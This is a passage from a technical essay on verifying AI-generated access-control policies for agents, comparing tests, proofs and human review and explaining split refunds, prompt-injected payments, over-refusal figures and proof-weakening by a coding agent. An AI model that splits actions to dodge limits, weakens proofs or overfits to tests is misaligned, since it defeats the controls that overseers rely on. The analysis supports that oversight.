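A solver can find the cases for the first three. No program can list exceptions that nobody wrote down, so the fourth is open-ended to give the manager a chance to remember the kettles.

Asking for the manager's answer before showing the policy's decision would probably help. On an approval screen, an inattentive manager clicks "yes" and the fault goes through. If the policy denies about half of the requests, a manager who automatically answers "yes" will soon contradict it, and a program can flag the conflicts. This is an inference from the approval figures, and neither the PolicySummarizer study nor the AutoCedar study tested it.

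Sending reviewers only the changes that widen access would leave them more time for each one. A team can also measure its reviewers' attention as Anthropic did, by planting known faults in some of the policies they review and removing those faults before release. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, so the team would have to keep planting faults to get a more precise estimate.

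## Which check catches which errors, and at what cost?

A team that plants faults to test its reviewers could put the same faults through its other checks and compare the results. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for machine-generated policies, so the table below combines scattered measurements with reasoning about how each check works. An asterisk marks an entry supported by at least one measurement.

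| Error | Static checks | Tests | Replay | Proof | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad syntax | Reliably* | Reliably | Reliably | Reliably | Sometimes |
| Missing field | Reliably* | Sometimes | Sometimes | Reliably | Sometimes |
| Wrong boundary | Not at all | Sometimes | Sometimes | Reliably | Sometimes |
| Rare over-permission | Not at all | Sometimes | Sometimes | Reliably | Sometimes* |
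| Conflict between rules | Sometimes* | Sometimes | Sometimes | Reliably | Sometimes |
| Reversed meaning | Not at all* | Reliably | Sometimes* | Reliably | Sometimes |
| Misread requirement | Not at all* | Sometimes* | Sometimes | Sometimes* | Sometimes |
| Missing requirement | Not at all | Not at all | Sometimes | Not at all | Sometimes |

"Static checks" here means parsing, type checking and comparing names. "Proof" means using a solver to compare the policy with a target written for the organisation. A misread requirement is one that the model misinterpreted or skipped, and a missing requirement is one that nobody wrote down. The first six rows of the table cover cases where the tests and the target are correct.

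### Which entries rest on measurement?

Only nine of the forty entries have an asterisk, and some of those are based on very little evidence. Both asterisks for reversed meaning come from the same telecom rule in *NOMOS*. The rule passed every static check and then failed the replay. The asterisk for human review comes from the study in which 12 of 41 people missed access outside the "reports" bucket. That access was broad, so people might miss a rare case more often.

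The evidence on static checks is better. *NOMOS* reports that faulty rules got through when the check for missing arguments was switched off. Its results on conflicts were mixed. One check removed two contradictory rule-tool pairings in retail, but the compiler still accepted two rules that blocked each other.

Mostofa and colleagues found that 99% to 100% of generated policies were syntactically valid after a model had repaired them using the validator's error messages. In a trial, the model repaired 49 of 51 invalid policies and rules when given these messages, but none when given three valid policies as examples instead. Valid Rego policies still disagreed with about a fifth of their tests, so fixing the syntax may leave many errors of meaning.

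The asterisks for misread requirements mean that checks can miss these errors. AutoCedar's solver approved 19 wrong policies because their targets were wrong, and NOMOS did not enforce the clauses its compiler had skipped. Mostofa and colleagues' results suggest that tests from a second model expose some misreadings.

The other entries are based on reasoning. A reversed rule gives the wrong decision on almost any request it covers, so one good test is usually enough to catch it. A wrong boundary may affect only a single value, which tests can miss. A proof covers every value, but "reliably" assumes that the solver reaches an answer.

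Preventing an error can be easier than detecting it. In an early version of NOMOS, the model wrote rules in no fixed form, and some of them blocked exactly the cases that the policy permitted. The developers then required every rule to take the form "block when" followed by a condition, and these reversals disappeared.

### The bugs in Cedar itself

The best direct comparison of proofs and tests comes from the development of Cedar. It covers the policy engine and its tools, which people wrote, so it is only indirect evidence about machine-generated policies.

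*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote two versions of the software. They proved properties of a short model written in Lean, and wrote the production code separately in Rust, a more widely used language. They then used differential random testing, in which a program runs millions of random policies and requests through both versions and reports any disagreement. For parts that had no model, such as the parser, they tested general properties, for example whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

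| How the developers found the bugs | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 |
| Comparing the engine with its model on random inputs | 6 |
| Comparing the validator with its model on random inputs | 4 |
| Random tests of the parser and formatter | 8 |
| Random tests of whether approved policies cause type errors | 3 |

Random testing found 21 bugs and proof work found 4, but these counts aren't a fair comparison of the two methods. Eight of the 21 were in the parser and formatter, for which there was nothing to prove. Another three violated a property that the developers hadn't finished proving, so the proof might have exposed them later. Some disagreements between the model and the production code came from mistakes in the model, such as rejecting a valid internet address that the production code accepted.

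Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Six were in functions or types of input that the tests didn't cover, such as badly formed policies. The other three occurred only on inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce. One of these three bugs made the validator run forever. The random tests ran for six hours a day on each part of the software and never triggered it, but the developers found it while proving that every function eventually stops.

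One generator reached every line of the code, but in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false". The developers added a second generator, which reduced this to 9.7%. Similarly, a policy test suite could cover every rule with requests that are too simple to reveal a fault.

Cedar's developers could also run millions of tests without working out any answers by hand, because the Lean model supplied the right answer to every request. Most organisations can't test a generated policy this way because they have no second version to compare it with.

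### Newer evidence about proofs and tests

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the Lean proofs behind Cedar's analysis tools. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translation from policies to formulas simplified its output and handled errors. Torlak doesn't say how many bugs there were, so they can't be added to the comparison above.

*SymCert* also describes a demonstration tool that analysed eight sets of example policies published by Cedar's developers. The tool reported possible mistakes in three of them, where one rule made another redundant or hid its effect. Cedar experts presumably wrote these examples with care, so similar faults are probably common elsewhere.

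Two recent compiler projects apply proofs to software written by AI. Compilers translate programs into instructions for a computer. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code write a compiler and its proofs in 34 days. Tests quickly exposed common bugs, such as an instruction that overwrote a value still in use. Proofs exposed rarer bugs, including one where the compiler produced no code for copying a number from one particular kind of storage to another.

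Testing exposed one bug that a proof could easily have missed. The compiler used a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. Rinard's formal model described the processor but not the operating system, so it did not rule this out. Running the programs on a real computer revealed what was in effect a missing requirement. A log-only trial can similarly reveal missing requirements for a policy.

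*CompCert4Lean* (2026) also used tests to cover a gap in its proofs. Coding agents converted an existing verified compiler to Lean in six weeks. The new proofs relate the compiler to its own formal definitions, so the developers compared it with the original on about 22,000 test records. Only 37 outputs differed. Two came from programs whose behaviour is undefined in C, and 35 came from mixing code from different compilers. The tests also detected every fault that the developers planted in the new compiler.

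### Computing costs

Writing and checking a policy takes little computing. For AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues report an average of $0.04 and 25 seconds per task with GPT-5.5, and $0.02 and 9 seconds with Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the schema and the target, which came with every task.

In the experiment with different error messages, one attempt at each of the 100 tasks cost $1.42 in total. Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's full messages cost $5.83 and solved 15 more tasks, or about 29 cents extra for each additional task solved. The run with Cedar's error messages cost $5.73, so AutoCedar's messages added little to the cost.

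Tests can take longer to generate than the policy. Mostofa and colleagues' system took about one minute per application to write and repair a policy, and about four minutes to produce the tests. Proofs about individual policies are faster. In Torlak's trial, the typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to prepare and less than 40 to solve, and no set of policies took more than seven seconds in total.

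Using NOMOS to compile the airline policy cost $1.02 with a commercial frontier model. A smaller model run on the developers' own computers had no per-use charge.

### Delay at run time

Checks that run before deployment don't slow the agent down, but enforcement at run time can. NOMOS's compiled rules took an average of 3 microseconds per decision. Its developers also rebuilt another team's checker, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something. Simulated conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with this checker, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the compiled rules. The checker made 347 model calls over 250 conversations.

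The agent completed about as many tasks with either method. When the developers switched the checker to a smaller local model, the agent became much less consistent, completing 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% under the compiled rules. The comparison uses the developers' reconstruction of a rival system, so the original might be faster or more accurate.

### People's time

Human review costs far more than computing. Mostofa and colleagues' reviewers needed 30 to 60 seconds for each test, or 3.25 to 6.5 hours for their sample of 390. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each test costs $0.50 to $1 to review, so reviewing one or two tests costs about as much as generating the policy and its whole test suite.

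Building the tools for a proof can take months. Torlak recorded 158 hours of work on the models behind Cedar's analysis and 505 on the proofs, in total about four months of full-time work. After that, modelling five analyses and proving them correct took one working day. Extending the system to cover three new Cedar features took between a few minutes and eight days each. An organisation that uses Cedar doesn't have to repeat this work, so its main task is writing the target.

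AI can reduce the labour of writing proofs, but someone still has to check what has been proved. Rinard's agent spent nearly all its working time searching for proofs, and the finished project had about four lines of proof for every line of code. When a proof was difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left steps unproved. Lean flags unproved steps, but it cannot check whether a weakened theorem still covers what the developer wanted to prove.

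Some preparation costs are harder to estimate, though writing and approving a target could easily cost more than all the computing. The NOMOS developers had to define 34 conditions for three domains and write code to evaluate each one. Their comparison gives the cost of hand-written rules only as "engineer time". It is also unknown how long people would take to approve AutoCedar's targets.

### Legitimate work refused

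A policy also has a cost when it refuses work that people wanted done. The NOMOS developers measured this on AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on AI agents, with a separate set of rules for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Successful attacks without and with the rules | Tasks completed without and with the rules, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
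| Email, calendar and files | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

Task completion fell by between 5 and 76 percentage points. The losses in travel and banking were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two weren't. Many of the rules block actions on a person, file or address that the user didn't name. This stops attackers, but it also stops ordinary requests in which the agent has to look something up. For example, one user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill.

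In the Slack results, fixing a faulty rule stopped the attacks but made the agent much less useful. The rule read an argument that its tools didn't have, so it never refused anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. A static check found the fault, and the compiler replaced the condition with a broader one that worked. Successful attacks fell to zero, but task completion fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A team that accepted the automatic repair without measuring task completion would have missed this drop.

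Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If one task in 100 is attacked, then over 10,000 tasks the banking rules would prevent about 47 successful attacks and lose about 820 legitimate tasks, or roughly 18 for each attack prevented. The rules for email, calendar and files would prevent about 7 successful attacks and lose more than 2,200 legitimate tasks, or roughly 300 for each attack prevented. Those rules would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least 300 times as much harm as a lost task.

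### How much do several checks miss together?

Suppose each check misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, three checks together miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8% of errors. But checks based on the same documents all miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. Let s be the share of errors that every check misses, m the share of the other errors that each check misses, and k the number of checks. Then

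share missed = s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

If 5% of errors come from unwritten requirements, which none of the three checks catches, and the checks together miss 0.8% of the rest, they miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, of all errors. That is about seven times the 0.8% they would miss if they were fully independent.

| Number of checks | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 5% of errors escape every check |
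| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |

When the checks have the same blind spot, a fourth check reduces the share of errors missed by only 0.6 percentage points, and no number of similar checks can bring it below 5%. If the team instead adds a conversation with a manager that uncovers half of the unwritten requirements and nothing else, the share missed falls from 5.8% to about 3.3%. On its own, this conversation would look like a poor check because it catches only 2.5% of all errors.

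The 20% and 5% figures are invented, and the checks' misses are unlikely to be fully independent, even for written requirements. A rule with several exceptions may be hard for both the model that writes the tests and the person who reviews the policy.

Using a check as feedback for the model can also make the check less useful. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a free tool for proving properties of policies, warns that an AI agent may overfit a policy to existing tests, so that it passes them but fails on other requests. A team can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the model. If the model can't change the property being proved, proofs are less vulnerable because they cover every request.

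### When is another check worth buying?

Another check is worth buying if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, including the time people spend on false alarms. The table above gives the reduction in missed errors. Suppose a draft policy contains one error on average, and each error that reaches enforcement costs the shop $2,000:

- The third check reduces the share missed by about 3 percentage points, so it is worth about $61 per policy.
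- The fourth check reduces it by 0.6 points, which is worth about $12.
- The conversation with the manager reduces it by 2.5 points, which is worth $50.

If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, the conversation is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 50 minutes. A fourth automatic check that costs a few cents is also worthwhile if it raises few false alarms. But if each false alarm takes ten minutes of someone's time, two per policy would cost $20, more than the check is worth.

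The calculation depends on the possible harm. If a rule lets managers refund any amount, an error might cost $50,000, and the fourth check would then be worth about $300. The calculation also depends on how often the policy is redrafted. A person has to read each new draft, but a program can compare every draft with the same target for almost nothing, which spreads the cost of writing the target over many drafts.

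To find out which checks overlap, a team could run all of them on every draft for a few months, even if the draft has already failed one, and record the results. If two checks nearly always fail the same drafts, the team can drop the more expensive one. The records won't include errors that every check missed. The team can learn about those only from complaints and incidents after the policy takes effect, or from people who remember something that the documents left out.

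## Why can a policy pass every check and still fail its principle?

The online shop has now fixed the three faults in its refund policy. Support staff can refund up to and including $200, the 90-day limit uses a date from the order records, and nobody can refund their own order. Then a customer complains about a $300 order. A support worker can't refund $300, so they have the agent refund $150 and, a minute later, another $150 on the same order.

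The policy allows both refunds, because each is for less than $200 and the order is recent and belongs to somebody else. A solver would correctly prove that the policy meets all four of the shop's requirements. But under the shop's principle, no junior employee can hand out large sums alone, and these two refunds let one hand out $300 alone. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies failed because their targets didn't match the requirements. Here the target matches the requirements, but the requirements don't rule out everything the principle forbids.

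A policy can pass every check and still fail its principle without anyone being dishonest. When the gate in *NOMOS* blocks a call, it returns an error that names the rule and its clause so the agent can make a new plan. An agent that receives such an error about a $200 limit could easily respond by sending the money in two parts.

### Five causes of one failure

Somebody forgot a requirement, but writing it down would not have been enough. At least five things could contribute to the split refund:

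| Cause | In the refund example |
| --- | --- |
| Unstated requirement | Nobody wrote that the $200 limit covers all refunds on an order |
| Coarse vocabulary | A request has no field for the amount already refunded |
| Measurable stand-in | The size of one refund stands in for the sum an employee gives away |
| No memory | The engine decides each refund without reference to earlier ones |
| Changed world | The shop set the limit when each refund meant filling in a form, and an agent can issue several in seconds |

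Fixing one cause at a time makes the causes easier to tell apart. Suppose the shop adds the requirement "support staff may refund up to $200 per order". The model still can't write a working rule, because neither the request nor the engine's data contains the earlier refund. If the shop supplies the running total but not the requirement, nothing requires the policy to use it. With both, the policy blocks the split refund. But a support worker could still refund $200 on each of ten orders placed by a friend, because the per-order amount is also only a stand-in for what the shop cares about.

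The requirements people leave unstated are often ones everybody knows, such as Kiro's example that a payment can't be refunded twice. Moving a policy to a new setting can do as much damage as leaving out a requirement, as ActGov's developers found when they moved one between benchmarks.

### An airline rule that reached past its clause

A coarse vocabulary caused a measurable error in *NOMOS*. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiler turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights when the ticket is basic economy. The same tool also changes the cabin, so the rule blocks changes such as basic economy to business, which another clause of the policy permits as long as the flights stay the same.

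The rule's condition reads only the reservation number, so it returns the same result whether the customer wants to change flights or upgrade the cabin. Unlike the telecom rule, whose meaning was reversed, this rule appears to match the sentence it encodes, and it passed the static checks and the replay.

The developers then examined calls in successful runs that the compiled rules would have refused. This rule accounted for 15 of them, all attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were wrong under the policy's own text. A model judging the calls would have refused the other 11 for reasons the rule doesn't cover, such as how the agent had presented the price. Fourteen of the 15 came from one task, so the error may be rare in practice.

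The developers' other measure of wrongful refusals could not have found the error. It compared the compiled rules with a separate, hand-written set, which agreed with all 228 of the airline refusals. But the hand-written set has the same mistake, since it also blocks every use of the tool on a basic-economy ticket. Perfect agreement between two rule sets is weak evidence when both use the same vocabulary. The error also slightly inflated the violation count for the agent without a gate. Ten of its 234 violations were cabin changes that broke no other rule, and excluding them lowers the violation rate from 66.3% to 63.5%.

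### Payments the user never wanted

The banking rules in the same paper show how a stand-in can fail. The principle is presumably that the agent pays only what the user wants to pay. A program can't observe what the user wants, so one rule allows payments to anyone the user has named or paid before. Another rule requires that the user requested the change, but its code counts any payment to such a recipient as requested.

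These rules stopped every attempt to pay the attacker's own account, but an attacker's instructions could still cause payments to people already in the user's history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 simulated attacks, for a total of $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments of $10,000, in a task where the user had only asked a question.

The policy permits all of those payments, and the benchmark recorded no successful attack because the money didn't reach the attacker. As with the split refund, the rules check who receives a payment but don't limit the total, so four instalments pass as easily as one payment. The developers suggest tying each payment to a request for that specific payment, but they haven't tested this. Such a rule would match the principle more closely, though a program would still have to interpret the user's request.

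### What a high block rate can't show

People found the errors described so far by examining individual decisions. Summary figures can hide such errors, as the evaluation in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* illustrates. It used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so another research team had written one with 88 rules and hand-coded guardrails for 23 of them. The new pipeline generated Cedar rules from the same 88, and a model added more from the guardrail code. The researchers then replayed recorded runs through the combined rules.

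Many tasks only look up information, so the most informative figures cover runs in which the agent tried to change a record:

| Tools the agent had | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Purpose-built tools with the hand-coded guardrails | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The generated rules probably cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, as the paper argues. But they blocked 98% of the ordinary runs and 100% of those designed to provoke a violation, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

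Let v be the share of runs that really violate the policy, c the share of those that the rules block, and w the share of legitimate runs that they block wrongly. Then

block rate = v × c + (1 − v) × w

Very different policies can have the same block rate:

| | v | c | w | Block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate rules, careless agent | 98% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Over-restrictive rules, careful agent | 20% | 100% | 97.5% | 98% |

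A higher block rate is therefore an improvement only if w is low, and the replay didn't measure w. The researchers say they evaluated coverage, not how useful the agent remained. They also report from their own field testing that people tend to write overly strict policies when the stakes are high.

To measure w, people who know what the policy is for would have to read the blocked runs and decide which should have gone ahead. Even if they found few mistakes, the rules could have blocked most of the legitimate runs. The rules blocked 253 ordinary runs that attempted a change and allowed only 6. If 25 of those blocks were wrong, the rules would have blocked 25 of at most 31 legitimate runs, or about 81% or more.

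The blocks may all have been correct by the letter of the policy. Two of the rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. If the recorded agents never did either, every block was correct. It is less clear whether the blocks served the policy's purpose, since asking "are you sure?" may add little when a doctor has just told the agent to order a test. The developers in *NOMOS* had a similar problem with their first banking policy, which required confirmation in a separate message. Each benchmark task gave the user only one message, so the agent could never get that confirmation, and the developers rewrote the clause. A review of wrongful refusals should therefore record, for each blocked run, both whether the requirements forbade the action and whether the people responsible would have wanted it stopped.

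Running the agent with the rules enforced takes less effort but gives a rougher measure. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a plan before the agent starts and then checks each tool call. Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents always followed the rules, and their task completion rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The completion rates are more informative than the perfect conformance score, which is unsurprising because the system blocks any call that would break the rules.

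### The same problem in legal philosophy

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary would not settle the question. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how general words have clear cases and some doubtful ones.

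Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the margin of unclear cases. Lawmakers don't know every situation that will arise, and their aims are partly unsettled until one does. The lawmakers who wrote the park rule wanted quiet, but they may never have considered how much quiet they would give up for children's enjoyment. Somebody has to make that choice for the first time when a child brings a toy car to the park.

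A policy engine always returns allow or deny, even when a rule's terms have open texture, because whoever supplies the data has to settle the unclear cases first. If the shop adds a field called `faulty`, an employee still has to decide whether a blue kettle that looks slightly green is faulty before the engine can apply the rule.

The split refund is a different kind of failure, because no word in the rule is unclear. A refund of $150 is plainly within a limit of $200. Frederick Schauer discusses such cases in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule targets a feature that usually accompanies the harm it is meant to prevent, but the match is imperfect. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to avoid disturbances. In Schauer's terms, the ban is over-inclusive relative to its justification because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a shouting customer. The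 airline rule is over-inclusive, and the refund limit is under-inclusive.

Schauer argues that a rule has no effect of its own if it gives way whenever it conflicts with its purpose. People often want a rule because they don't trust whoever would otherwise judge the purpose, or because others need to be able to predict the result. Schauer's argument answers views like Lon Fuller's. In 1958, replying to an essay by Hart, Fuller argued that people can't even interpret a rule sensibly without its purpose. His example was a group who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial.

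This defence of rules is especially strong for AI agents. If the agent could exceed the refund limit whenever it concluded that a larger refund served the shop's purpose, a customer with a moving story could get past the limit. A limit that nobody can talk the agent out of will sometimes fail to match its purpose. That doesn't justify this particular mismatch, though, because a limit per order would be just as firm.

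### How much of the gap is permanent?

Some of the mismatch is a matter of arithmetic. If two situations produce identical requests, any policy treats them the same. If the principle would allow one and deny the other, every possible policy is wrong about one of them. For each distinct request r, let a(r) be the number of times it should be allowed and d(r) the number of times it should be denied. Even the best policy makes at least this many errors:

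Σ min(a(r), d(r)), summed over every distinct request r

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests that are identical in the data the engine receives. Each comes from support staff and is for $150 on someone else's recent order. The customer deserves the refund in all but 100 cases. The best policy allows every request and makes 100 errors, a number that testing, proof and redrafting can't reduce.

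Now suppose the shop adds a field that records whether the order has had a refund before, and this is true of 60 of the undeserved refunds and 20 of the deserved ones. The best policy then denies repeat refunds. It wrongly refuses 20 customers and still wrongly pays 40, for a total of 60 errors, down from 100. These numbers are invented, but better data will often remove part of the gap and create a few new errors of the opposite kind.

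Laws are crude partly because they have to be short enough for people to learn. A policy engine can apply thousands of exceptions in a fraction of a second, so a machine-enforced policy could in principle fit its purpose much more closely than a law does. But somebody still has to think of the exceptions and supply the facts they depend on.

I therefore think missing memory and missing fields are mostly temporary causes, because a shop can usually fix them once it notices them. A stand-in can get closer to the real aim but rarely reaches it. Hart's two reasons, situations nobody foresaw and choices nobody had made, account for the permanent part. People can write down each unstated requirement once they notice it, but no test can show that they have found them all. Nobody appears to have measured how large the permanent part is for a typical policy.

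### Software that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Researchers have measured a comparable gap for AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, marks a proposed change (a patch) as correct if the project's tests pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

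The maintainers who reviewed the patches would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than on the tests. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem.

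To adjust its result, METR also gave the reviewers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of them. So people who know the purpose well still disagree with each other, or with past decisions, about a third of the time. If two managers at the shop would disagree about one refund in ten, an evaluation that uses one manager's answers as the truth can't show that a policy is better than about 90% right.

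The one-half figure probably overstates the equivalent gap for access policies, because maintainers also reject code that is long-winded or breaks the project's conventions, and a clumsily worded policy can still make the right decisions. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Studies that counted only incorrect behaviour found smaller gaps. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), one found that 7.8% of patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. Another examined 251 patches by hand and found that 12.75% were incorrect but had still passed.

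Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that a project's tests are often too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample. Among 27 problems whose patches had failed the tests, the maintainers found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

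Human acceptance is also only a proxy for meeting the principle. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes that coding agents had proposed to make programs faster. Projects accepted 57% of them, mostly without giving a reason. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also accepted its work. They accepted 209 of these within an hour, 97% of them without any human comment. The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence that a project's programs run faster.

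### Giving the policy a memory

The most direct remedy for the split refund is to let rules depend on earlier requests. AWS released Dogwood, a policy language built on Cedar, for this purpose in August 2026. Any Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service keeps a history of the agent's tool calls in each session, a series of related calls under one identifier. A rule can require an earlier event, count events, or add up their amounts.

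The shop could forbid a refund by support staff when

total refunded on this order in the last 24 hours, including this request > $200

The first $150 refund brings the total to $150, so the engine allows it. The next refund would bring the total to $300, so the engine denies it.

The protection is limited because a condition can cover at most 24 hours of history from a single session. A support worker could therefore issue the other $150 two days later. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session identifier and can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session, so such a limit isn't a security control against a determined caller. Totals don't carry over between sessions either.

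A policy can also fail its principle because of timing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. The example compares two rules that differ by a single word. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when all three requests arrive, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the engine denies the last one.

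A policy that adds up requests also depends on whether denied attempts count. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that a request event means any attempt, even one the engine denied, but the reference page on temporal policies says that the service records one for each authorized request. If denied attempts count, a support worker who mistakenly enters $250 can't then refund the correct $100 on the same order.

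Dogwood also provides less assurance than Cedar. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't work on conditions about the past, so a team can't prove properties of a policy set that includes such conditions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

For the refund case there is a simpler option. The shop's order records could store the amount already refunded, and the engine could read it along with the order's date. An ordinary Cedar rule would then permit a refund by support staff only when

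amount already refunded + this refund ≤ $200

This works across sessions and over the full 90 days, and a solver can still prove that no allowed request exceeds the limit. The shop has to update the record before the engine decides the next refund, or the engine could check two simultaneous requests against a total of zero. Dogwood is more useful when no existing record holds the relevant history, as with a rule that bars an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential files.

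Neither approach supplies a requirement that nobody has stated. For example, one formal rule in *SOTERIA* covers the whole sequence of an airline agent's calls and requires every refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. On its own, that rule would accept two full refunds based on one lookup. He and colleagues check by hand that every enforceable clause about changing data has a formal rule. This is a good safeguard against skipped clauses, but it can't reveal a clause the airline never wrote.

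### Cases judged by people who know the purpose

To find unstated requirements, a team can collect realistic cases, ask people who know the purpose what should happen, and compare their answers with the policy's decisions. The cases should describe situations and not just requests, because a request written in the policy's own vocabulary leaves out details the policy has no terms for. A manager who sees "support staff, $150, recent order" will say yes. But the same manager may say no after reading that "a support worker has already refunded $150 on this $300 order and wants to refund the rest", or may ask whether two separate items arrived broken.

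As with other tests, the team should keep these cases hidden from the model that writes the policy. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a software benchmark that takes this approach. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades patches with hidden tests and criteria written by maintainers, including whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

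Forty hours per case would be far too long for a shop's refund policy, but a manager could judge several dozen short cases in an afternoon. If two managers judged some of the same cases, the shop could see how often they agree. Where they disagree, the shop has found one of Hart's unsettled aims and must settle it before anyone can call the policy right or wrong. This method still misses situations that neither the managers nor whoever collected the cases thought of.

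### Sending unclear requests to a person

A policy can allow the clear cases and send the rest to somebody with more authority, who can apply the principle directly. In an AWS example, an agent can refund more than $500 only if a supervisor has approved that particular charge within the last 30 minutes.

Deciding which requests are unclear is difficult because it takes another rule. Under AWS's example, two refunds of $300 would need no approval. Neither refund in the shop's case looks unusual on its own, so a trigger based on amount wouldn't catch them. A trigger based on repeat refunds would catch them, but only if somebody had thought to add it and the engine had the data it needed.

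The shop could use floors and ceilings to choose more systematically which requests to escalate. It hasn't decided whether to allow requests that fall between the two, so those are natural candidates. For example, it could put a customer's first refund of up to $200 on an order inside the floor and leave repeat refunds open. Cedar can return only allow or deny, so the policy would deny an open request until the order records included a manager's approval.

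This suits the split refund better than a ban, because a customer with two broken items may deserve both payments. It also keeps the number of questions manageable. If 3% of 10,000 monthly refunds are repeats, managers would get about 14 questions per working day. If they had to review half of all refunds, they would soon start giving the kind of careless approvals that Anthropic observed.

Even an approval rule can be satisfied without serving its purpose. Suppose the shop requires two approvals for very large refunds so that no one person can authorise them. AWS warns that a simple count in its temporal policies counts events, not people, so one manager could satisfy the rule by approving twice.

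### Reviewing real decisions

Circumstances can change after a policy passes every check, and then the problem will show up only in real decisions. The shop might start selling furniture, so that a $200 limit blocks most of its ordinary refunds. Or staff might learn that splitting a refund to stay under the limit is quicker than finding a manager.

Each $150 refund looks normal in a list of individual decisions, but the pair stands out when a reviewer groups the list by order. Grouping by employee or customer would reveal the friend with ten orders. A chart of refund amounts can also help. If it shows many refunds just below the limit, and few were there before the shop introduced the limit, people or agents are probably fitting their requests to the rule.

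Review after deployment is slower than the other remedies, and the money has usually gone by the time anybody looks. Wrongful payments are also harder to find than wrongful refusals, as they are in replay and log-only trials, because customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received. To find them, a reviewer has to sample approved refunds and check what happened to each order.

When a review finds a mismatch, the shop can add the case to its tests and decide whether to add a new requirement. Each new exception has to go through the earlier checks, since it could conflict with an existing rule or create another way around the limit.

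The reviewer also needs to know the principle from a source other than the records. If staff have split refunds for a year and nobody has objected, a new manager may assume the practice is the shop's policy.
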